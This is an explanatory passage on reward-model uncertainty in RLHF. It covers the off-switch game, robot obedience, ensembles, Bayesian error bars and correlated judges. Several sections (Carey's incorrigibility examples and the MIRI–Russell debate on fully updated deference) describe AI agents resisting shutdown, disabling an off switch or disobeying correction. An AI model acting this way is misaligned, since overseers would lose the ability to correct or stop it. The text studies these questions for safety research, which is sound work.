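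Worst-case planning has drawbacks. If the two unfamiliar squares had held gold worth 20 each, the direct route would have earned 54, but the robot would still have settled for 10. The planner's choice also depends on where each reward function's zero is set. If the designer sets every function to give one of two options a reward of 0, the planner picks that option unless the other is better under every function. Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero for each prompt, so a developer who wants to use the lowest of several models' scores must first choose a reference point.

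The worst case also covers only the rewards that the robot considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the robot must also know, among other things, which reward functions the designer could have chosen and how the robot would have behaved under each. Nobody has this information for a reward model with billions of parameters. But the comparisons the model learned from correspond to Alice's maps, and a feature that never varied in those comparisons corresponds to the lava.

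### The value of asking

An agent may also be able to ask someone before it acts. In the off-switch game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts without waiting, the average value is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the action only when it is good, and the average value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting, even though the robot's beliefs are the same in both cases.

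Replacing the robot's distribution over possible rewards with its average is harmless only if the robot cannot learn more about the reward. In the off-switch game it can, because the person's decision gives it new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

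People make mistakes, though. If the person misjudges good and bad actions alike with probability ε, waiting earns

$$0.6 \times 10(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4 \times 10\,\varepsilon = 6 - 10\varepsilon$$

which falls to 2, the value of acting, when ε reaches 40%. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting pays only if the person errs less often than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should therefore stop waiting once the person's error rate exceeds 5%.

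Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people who err more often when less is at stake. With moderate noise, a person would misjudge an action worth ±10 about 12% of the time and one worth ±1 about 45% of the time. The robot in the example should ask about the first and take the second without asking. A robot made more uncertain than the evidence warrants would ask more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it would be less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

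Developers cannot treat people's error rate as fixed, because training can raise it, as it did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. If the highest error rates in those experiments, 42.9% before RLHF and 58.5% after it, applied equally to good and bad actions, waiting in the example would earn 1.7 before training and 0.15 after it. Acting would earn more in both cases.

A person may also judge well but lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

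| Operating system | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs the code without asking on version 1 and asks only on version 2, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user is better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking. Garber and colleagues also prove that in some cases the assistant should ask less often when the user has more information.

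### When the robot's model of people is wrong

The robot's reason to wait also depends on whether its beliefs are sound. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders and infers from them what a person wants. The best such robot acts on the average of its beliefs. It obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise it obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when that order is the best action.

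This disobedience is helpful when the robot's model of the person is correct. But when the model left out some features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient and did little harm. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

In one proposed test, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether any preferences in its model could explain each one. If too many orders can't be explained, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them in the long run when it wasn't.

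*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which uncertainty offers no protection. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game.) In one, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. Only the person knows which value applies. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot read −50 as +54. The robot is still uncertain, but only between 2 and 54, so it takes the action whatever the person says. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and the true value is −50. These cases lower the average payoff by 2.5, more than the 1.9 that the other 95% can add at most.

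An off switch that the robot can ignore does not help, because the robot's beliefs still favour the action. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe alternative and switch off any robot that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. This fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it.

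Carey also found a gap in the ten-order test. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. Its model then predicts the person's orders perfectly, so the robot passes the test and does harm. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the robot's uncertainty about its reward is a feature or a bug, citing Milli and colleagues for the first view and Carey for the second. Milli and colleagues agree with Carey that a faulty model can make disobedience harmful, but they differ on how far the robot can be trusted to notice the fault. Carey's example is a strong reason to make the switch independent of the robot's reasoning.

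### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by waiting, a limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example, a robot that did this would earn 6, while one that waited for a person who errs 10% of the time would earn 5.

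The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *Updated deference* argues that an agent that is uncertain about human values should learn as much as it can from people and then act on its conclusions without them. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned anything. If some of its uncertainty can never be resolved, it will average over the remaining possibilities, which brings back the original puzzle.

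The agent has a reason to accept shutdown only because it expects people's choices to reflect human values. If their choices do reflect those values, the agent can learn about them by watching people. An obvious repair is to make the agent believe that it cannot learn this way, but that belief would also remove its reason to defer to people.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that the problem arises only if the agent starts out certain of something false, such as that people want the universe filled with paperclips. He also argued that continuing to observe is an action, so the agent has a reason to ask permission for it unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. And if the agent ended up slightly wrong about human values but still gave people 99.9% of what they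 could have had, he argued, they would probably be far better off than without it.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops asking when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any value-learning rule that people can currently write down to end up far from what they want. If someone found a correct rule, the agent would still not accept an off switch, though it would not need one.

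Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether an agent's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. Russell's 99.9% figure assumes that the remaining error stays small after optimisation, but it did not in the earlier example, where one response in a million was overrated. Yudkowsky's prediction covers every rule anyone can state, which is much more than the evidence supports. Whichever of them is right, the agent's willingness to be corrected is least reliable when its model is badly wrong, which is when developers most need to correct it.

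### From agents with beliefs to scores with error bars

These arguments about asking and deferring concern agents that act on their beliefs about what people want. RLHF does not explicitly build such an agent, because the optimiser only makes high-scoring responses more common. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* points out that training by gradient descent has no natural place for uncertainty about values. Russell objected that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods, but current reward models use only deep learning.

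Developers can still attach an error bar to each score, for example by measuring how much several reward models disagree. The error bar has no effect until someone writes a rule that uses it. The argument about selection carries over most easily, because a system does not need beliefs to shrink an uncertain score or subtract a penalty from it.

Inverse reward design carries over less well to reward models trained on human preferences. The robot was uncertain about lava because it reasoned about which maps Alice had used, but a reward model's error bar comes from how its scores vary under some estimation method. That error bar may be narrow even when a response is unfamiliar or when several reward models share the same error.

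Developers can use the calculation from the off-switch game to decide which responses to send to a person. A perfectly accurate check with a penalty of 1 point is worth making in the example, where it gains 4 points, but not when the system is already 95% sure, because it then gains only 0.5. But only the developers apply this rule. A policy trained on scores with error bars has no more reason to accept correction than one trained on the scores alone.

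## Estimating the uncertainty and testing the estimate

If developers train the same reward model twice from different random starting points, the two versions will score some responses differently. Their scores should nearly agree where the training comparisons determine them, and may differ widely elsewhere. Many error bars for reward models measure this variation, and the methods for estimating it differ mainly in how much compute they need.

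### Ensembles and cheaper substitutes

In a full ensemble, developers train several complete reward models with different random seeds, and sometimes on different random samples of the comparisons. They use the average of the models' scores as the final score and the standard deviation as the error bar. If five models score a response 1.2, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.6, the final score is 2.0 and the error bar is about 0.55. Five models take about five times as much compute as one, and the error bar is still rough. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) points out that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. The relative error for $K$ members is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, so it would still be about 32% with 20 members.

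The zero point of reward scores is arbitrary, which can also distort the uncertainty estimate. If two models agree on the gap between every pair of responses but one scores everything 100 points higher, the standard deviation of their scores for each response is about 71. *RewardUQ* recommends a training penalty that pulls every model's scores towards zero. A developer can instead measure how much the models disagree about the gap between two responses.

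Ensembles that need less computation share most of one language model. That model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and several small networks, called heads, each turn the embedding into a score. Developers train only the heads. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads, and a penalty could keep each one close to its random starting point so that they did not all become alike.

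Each member can instead have its own adapter, a small set of extra weights in the layers of the shared language model. Members can then differ in how they process the response, and not only in how they use the finished embedding, as heads do. A third method, dropout, uses a single model that scores the same response several times, with random parts of its embedding switched off each time. The variation between these scores is the error bar.

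### An error bar from one head

A Bayesian last layer needs only one head. The score is a weighted sum $r = \theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the embedding and $\theta$ holds the weights. Developers calculate how far the weights could move without fitting the comparisons much worse. The Laplace approximation treats the plausible weights as normally distributed around the best fit, with a spread that depends on how sharply the loss rises on either side. The error bar is then

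$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$. The factor $w_i$ is largest when the two responses have close scores, and $\lambda$ represents a prior belief that the weights are near zero.

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one for detail and one for mentions of goblins. In each of 100 comparisons, the responses differ by 1 in detail and not at all in goblins. With $\lambda = 1$ and every $w_i = 1$, a response with one unit of detail has an error bar of $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, while a response with one unit of goblins has an error bar of 1. The error bar for goblins is about ten times wider because the comparisons contain no information about goblins, much as Alice's maps contained none about lava.

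This only works if the embeddings differ. If the language model gives a real quotation and an invented one the same embedding, the two responses get the same score and error bar. *RewardUQ* also leaves out the factors $w_i$ to save computation. Without them, the formula for the error bar doesn't include what people chose, so the error bar would be just as narrow if they had split evenly as if they had always preferred the detailed response.

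Hahami and colleagues report that the method requires one pass through the language model and a calculation that grows with the square of the embedding's length. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, this calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the billions a large language model performs for every token it reads.

### When people disagree

The error bars described so far measure epistemic uncertainty, so with enough comparisons of every kind they would shrink towards zero, even if people split evenly on a pair. To represent that disagreement, a reward model has to output a spread as part of its prediction.

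Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) developed such models in *Distributional Preference Learning* to deal with hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's judgements but is not part of the reward model's input. In their example, the hidden context is the income of people using a chatbot for college applicants. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so an ordinary reward model learns to score that information low.

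In one version of their method, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. The probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives 92%. If both are 2, it gives 64%. A gap of 0.25 with standard deviations of 0.5 would also give 64%, so one pair of responses cannot show whether people disagree or merely find the two nearly equal. Comparisons with other responses can, because a response that divides people will sometimes lose to poor ones and sometimes beat excellent ones.

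Another version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposed camps. Hahami and colleagues also describe quantile models, which learn, for example, the score that a response would exceed 90% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the idea on invented data. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number, while an option $a$ of 0.8 or more was worth $2a$ to half of people and nothing to the other half, so every option's average value was its own number. But they prove that an ordinary reward model trained on random pairs ranks options by the share of comparisons they win. Option 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons and 0.9 wins 50%, so the ordinary model ranks 0.79 above 0.9. The distributional models showed a wide spread for the options that divided people.

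They then used a real dataset in which half of the comparisons reflected helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. To measure the effect of hidden context, they calculated

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

which is the share of the variation in value that the responses themselves explain. The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 when trained only on helpfulness and 0.77 when trained only on harmlessness. Trained on both, it had 0.53. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both detected the mixture, but 0.53 indicated a mixture in one version and a single objective in the other, so a developer can compare values only within one method.

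The spread also helped identify harmful answers. On prompts written to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher than the safe one 25.1% of the time. The version with evenly spaced scores did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked responses by their average score, but only 13.4% of the time when it used a very pessimistic score, the lowest 1% of each response's predicted distribution. With the pessimistic score, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The experiment did not include training a policy on these scores, so the result concerns only how the reward model ranks existing responses.

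Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their spread does not measure uncertainty from limited data. To separate that uncertainty from disagreement among people, a developer could train an ensemble of distributional models. Suppose all five members give a response about Pell Grants a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 3. All five then predict that people disagree about the response. For a response in Welsh, each member might predict a standard deviation of 0.5, but with means anywhere from −2 to 4. Here the members lack data, and more comparisons in Welsh would help. The standard deviation of 0.5 is also a guess about unfamiliar text, so it is weak evidence of how much Welsh speakers would disagree. Having several people judge the same pair would measure that disagreement more directly.

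| Method | Passes through a language model per response | Uncertainty captured |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble of K models | K, each through a separate model | Epistemic |
| K heads on one language model | 1 | Epistemic, given a fixed embedding |
| K adapters | K | Epistemic |
| Dropout, as tested in *RewardUQ* | 2, one of them through the starting model | Epistemic |
| Bayesian last layer | 1 | Epistemic, given a fixed embedding |
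| Mean-and-variance or quantile model | 1 | Aleatoric |

### Testing an error bar

A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. Suppose it gives one response about a 90% chance of being preferred in each of 200 pairs, and people choose that response in 160 of them. The prediction is then 10 percentage points too high. To compute the expected calibration error, developers group predictions with similar probabilities into bins and average the sizes of these gaps, giving more weight to bins with more pairs. They have to include each pair in both orders, because if they only used predictions for the response people chose, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin.

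Good calibration is easy to achieve with useless predictions. A model that always predicts 50% has a calibration error of zero.

Hahami and colleagues attribute some poor calibration to the training labels. If one rater is 51% sure that A is better and another is 99% sure, both usually record the same choice. Hahami and colleagues recommend using each rater's confidence as the label and training with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The usual logarithmic loss can also use such labels, so recording confidence probably matters more than changing the loss.

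These tests check the predicted preference, so the error bar needs a separate test. *RewardUQ* adds and subtracts a multiple of the error bar to get a range for each score. If A's range is 1.5 to 2.5 and B's is 0.5 to 1.5, the gap between the scores is between 0 and 2, so the preference for A is between 50% and 88%. *RewardUQ* tests these bounds by counting only the cases where the observed frequency falls outside them, so very wide bounds pass.

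A four-way count shows whether the error bars are narrow when the model is right and wide when it is wrong. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' ranges do not overlap. Invented results for 1,000 pairs might look like this:

| | Right order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 500 | 40 |
| Unconfident | 300 | 160 |

The model is wrong on 7% of its confident predictions and 35% of its unconfident ones. If a developer sent the 460 unconfident pairs to people, they would see 160 of the 200 mistakes.

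*RewardUQ* condenses the four counts into a single ranking score:

$$\frac{\text{confident and right}}{\text{right} + \alpha\cdot\text{wrong}} - \frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \alpha\cdot\text{right}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score measures only how much more often the model is confident when right than when wrong. Higher values of $\alpha$ give more credit for accuracy. *RewardUQ* uses 0.2, which gives the example above a score of 0.48. A model with the same 80% accuracy but no error bars would be confident about everything and score 0.40. With 90% accuracy, it would score 0.62 and beat the model with useful error bars. Developers who want to know whether the error bars help should therefore also look at the four counts.

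### What *RewardUQ* found

*RewardUQ* compares head ensembles, ensembles of eight adapters, dropout and the Bayesian last layer. Each method was trained on three sets of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on RewardBench. Training started from either general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

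The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on the smallest dataset. The choice and size of the starting model made the most difference. Head ensembles and Bayesian last layers, which leave the language model unchanged, did much better when they started from Skywork models. With a general-purpose starting model, adapters and dropout did better, because they also train the language model.

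The gains from larger models tapered off, which the team attributes to overconfidence. The calibration error was usually below 0.10 and the error of the bounds below 0.04. However, the head ensemble's bounds were much worse with the largest general-purpose model.

The finding about starting models is good practical advice, but part of it reflects accuracy rather than better uncertainty estimates. The ranking score improves with accuracy even when the error bars contain no information, and the Skywork models had been trained on roughly 400 times as many comparisons as were in the smallest dataset. The team reports that the Skywork models also gave more answers that were both confident and right, and had a better balance between these and confident mistakes.

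The comparison left out full ensembles and mean-and-variance models, and no policies were trained with the estimates. RewardBench contains ordinary responses, so it can't show whether the error bars widen on the responses that optimisation favours. The shared starting model could also make the error bars less reliable. If training on Skywork's 26 million pairs led it to overrate confident answers, all 20 heads would start from an embedding shaped by that preference.

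### How many judges an ensemble is worth

The effect of shared errors on an average follows from a short calculation. Let $J$ judges, which may be reward models or language models, score the same response with errors $e_1, \dots, e_J$. Each error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $J$ variances, each equal to $\sigma^2$, and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$, so

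$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\Big(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho(J-1)}{J}\right)$$

With independent errors, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. Correlated judges are therefore worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For four judges with a correlation of 0.5, the variance is $\sigma^2(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.625\,\sigma^2$, and the four count as 1.6. A hundred such judges count as 1.98, and no number of them can count as more than $1/\rho = 2$.

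Disagreement between the judges does not reveal how large the remaining error is. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, all independent of one another. If $D$ is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

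The shared part does not appear in the formula for $D$, so disagreement measures only the individual errors, which averaging reduces anyway. Take four judges whose shared error has a variance of 1 and whose individual errors have a variance of 0.1. Their expected disagreement is 0.075, and the variance of their average is 1.025. Four other judges have no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 2. Their expected disagreement is 1.5, twenty times as large, but their average has a variance of 0.5, so a developer who trusted the ensemble with less disagreement would choose the worse one.

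$D$ also rises when one judge scores every response to a prompt three points higher than the other judges do, but this does not change which response wins.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

The proof by Afrin and Shihab that scores alone cannot expose a shared error takes only a few lines. They write judge $j$'s score for a response $y$ as

$$r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + e_j(y)$$

where $q$ is the response's target quality, $b_j$ is a constant that the judge adds to every response to this prompt, and $e_j$ is the judge's error, which averages zero over the responses. Now take any function $h(y)$ that also averages zero. Add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

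$$q'(y) = q(y) + h(y), \qquad e_j'(y) = e_j(y) - h(y)$$

The two changes cancel, so every judge's score stays the same. Anything a developer could calculate from the scores, including the judges' disagreement, also stays the same. But the quality and the shared error are now different.

In the following example, $h$ is +2 for the plain answer and −2 for the answer with an invented quotation:

| | Plain answer | Answer with an invented quotation |
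|---|---|---|
| Judge 1's score | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Judge 2's score | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Quality if the judges are roughly right | 2 | 4 |
| Quality if both overrate invented quotations | 4 | 2 |

Both possible sets of qualities fit the scores equally well. Choosing the answer with the quotation gains two points of quality if the judges are roughly right and loses two if they overrate quotations.

The proof still allows methods that make assumptions about the form of the shared error. One, called CARE, models hidden factors that influence several judges at once. Afrin and Shihab tried it on maths problems with five reward models, and it selected responses no better than those chosen by a plain average. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the policy solved only 3% of the problems. A wrong assumption about the shared error would also produce a wrong estimate, and we could not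 detect the mistake from the scores.

### Measuring the overlap between judges

To measure shared errors, researchers therefore need some reference outside the ensemble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used people's majority answers. Nine language models from seven companies judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each of these questions. Kohli also tested the models on RewardBench, with its own labels as the reference. To find out how well the panel would have done with independent errors, he simulated nine judges that had the same individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently:

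| Test | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI: the same task with other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI: which explanation fits better? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench: which response is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

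On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more correlated. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily, or estimating each judge's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated result. One method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench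 but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Some of the overlap might come from ambiguous questions, where a judge marked wrong may only have sided with a large minority of people. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people on the three language tasks. That comparison is biased in people's favor, because their own majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them make does not count as an error. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and the errors of newer models may overlap more or less.

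Afrin and Shihab found a similar overlap among reward models that score responses with a number. Their ensemble of four contained two versions of one small model and two larger models from other families. It was equivalent to only 1.56 independent judges on responses from one policy and 1.49 on responses from another, which corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.5. In best-of-32 selection, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's quality by 33% and 46% for the two policies, but reduced the loss in quality compared with the best available response by only 10% and 16%. They tested only one combination of four, so its particular members may explain part of the improvement.

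### What an outside check adds

The reference for those four reward models was a fifth reward model, whose own errors could distort the result. Any random error in the reference looks like an error that all the judges share. In the earlier example of four judges that count as 1.6, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, reference noise with a variance of 0.5 would make the judges appear to count as only 1.33. But if the reference overrates invented quotations as much as the judges do, this shared error disappears from the measurement, and the judges appear more independent than they are. The true figure could therefore be above or below 1.5.

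Two references can remove the noise if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. A developer measures the judges' errors against each reference and calculates the covariance between the two sets of results. Noise that appears in only one set doesn't add to the covariance on average. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the ensemble's error was 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 with one noisy reference and 0.623 with two.

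Two reward models from different families may not meet this condition. When two such models were used as references, their rankings of judges had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school maths problems. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so a judge that looked good by one reference could easily look bad by the other.

An exact verifier, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known solution, avoids these problems for the quality it checks. An answer's confidence and formatting don't affect the result, so when every judge scores a wrong answer highly, the verifier immediately reveals the shared error. Afrin and Shihab tried to turn this into a certificate, a limit on how much the ensemble overstates the chosen response's quality. The overstatement would exceed this limit only with a small, stated probability.

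They used the verifier and a held-out reward model as references, and compared two responses to each of 80 maths problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the ensemble's error was small, with a median of 0.017 across the ensembles and settings they tested. But a sample of 80 pairs could easily miss rare, large errors. To be 97.5% sure of an upper limit on the variance, they had to add a margin of

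$$4\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2 \times 80}} \approx 0.61$$

The 4 comes from the largest differences that the scales allow, and the 40 from the 2.5% chance of being wrong. This margin is about 36 times the measured variance. In all 855 cases, the resulting limit on the overstatement was at least as large as the largest error possible on the scale, so the certificate ruled out no possible error. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, and reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

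Even that would not produce a useful certificate for best-of-32 with these settings, because the limit would exceed 2, the largest possible error by Afrin and Shihab's definition. If developers knew the variance was exactly 0.017, the formula would still put the limit at about 5.3, because it allows for very rare but very large errors. A tighter version, also from Afrin and Shihab, would give about 2.9.

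A developer needs far less data for an estimate than for a guarantee. They could collect 400 answers that every judge scores highly and run the verifier on them. If it rejects 36, about 9% of such answers are wrong, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The estimate holds only for the policy that wrote the answers and for tasks that a program can mark. For other tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, the only outside reference is people's judgement.

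## Acting on the uncertainty in training and in referring cases to people

When a response's score has a wide error bar, developers can lower the score, give the response less influence on the policy, leave it out of training, or pass it to a person or a stronger judge. Only the last option adds new information about the response. The other three take little effort, but they discount or discard good responses along with bad ones.

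### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several reward models' scores into one:

- **Mean:** the average of the members' scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score that any member gives.
- **Variance-penalised:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, where developers choose λ.

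The mean does not penalise disagreement between members, so a policy can still earn a high reward for a response that one member badly overrates. Under the worst-case rule, a response's score is too high only if every member overrates it. The variance penalty lies between the two, and a larger λ lowers the score more when members disagree.

Hahami and colleagues found a single formula that contains all three rules. Imagine an adversary who wants the response to look bad and may change how much weight each plausible score receives. The adversary pays for departing from the original weights. If $p$ is the original distribution of scores and $Q$ the adversary's, the pessimistic score is

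$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

The same algebra that gave the optimal policy solves this problem, with one sign reversed. Let $Q^*$ be proportional to $p\,e^{-r/\beta}$. The expression in braces then equals

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The first term is never negative and is zero when $Q = Q^*$, so

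$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change the weights, and the formula gives the mean. When β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which is the worst-case rule. If the plausible scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes exactly

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

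which is the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. All ten score a rival response 0.9, so the rival's score is the same under every rule:

| Rule | Disputed response | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Formula, β = 1 | −0.46 | 0.9 |
| Gaussian form, β = 1 | −0.22 | 0.9 |
| Formula, β = 0.25 | −1.60 | 0.9 |
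| Gaussian form, β = 0.25 | −4.49 | 0.9 |
| Worst case | −2 | 0.9 |

The rival scores higher than the disputed response under every rule in the table except the mean. At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 93%. Under the exact formula, the disputed response scores higher only if β is above about 4.9.

At β = 0.25, the Gaussian form falls far below −2, although no weighted average of these ten scores could be less than −2. It treats the scores as a bell curve with a long lower tail, which they do not have. It also ignores whether the outliers are high or low. If eight members gave 0.4 and two gave 4.4, the mean and variance would be unchanged, so the Gaussian form at β = 1 would still give −0.22. The exact formula would give 0.62, because the outliers would now be high.

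Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian form for ensembles of three to ten members, which are too small to show the shape of the distribution. A developer who follows this advice could use the lowest score from any member as a floor.

### How averaging can raise an uncertain score

Bayesian averaging can also produce the opposite sign. One way to derive the optimal policy treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as proportional to the probability that a response is "optimal". If the score is uncertain, the usual Bayesian step is to average this probability over the plausible scores. Hahami and colleagues show that the response's effective score is then

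$$+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

which is never below the mean. For normally distributed scores it equals μ + σ²/(2β), so a wider error bar raises the score.

This is because the largest scores dominate an average of exponentials. In the earlier example, two equally plausible reward models score a response 10 and −4, so the mean is 3. With β = 1, the average of $e^{10}$ and $e^{-4}$ is about 11,000, or $e^{9.3}$, so the optimistic score is 9.3. The pessimistic formula gives −3.3.

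A developer cannot choose among these three numbers using probability theory alone. An optimistic score can help the developer decide which responses to collect feedback on, and *RewardUQ* lists methods that add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration. But if the optimistic score were used as a training reward, it would favour the responses whose scores are least reliable.

### Experiments with ensembles

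Coste and colleagues adapted the overoptimisation experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A reward model with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts in place of people. The team trained five smaller reward models on these labels, changing only the random seed, and optimised a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against them. In one version they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

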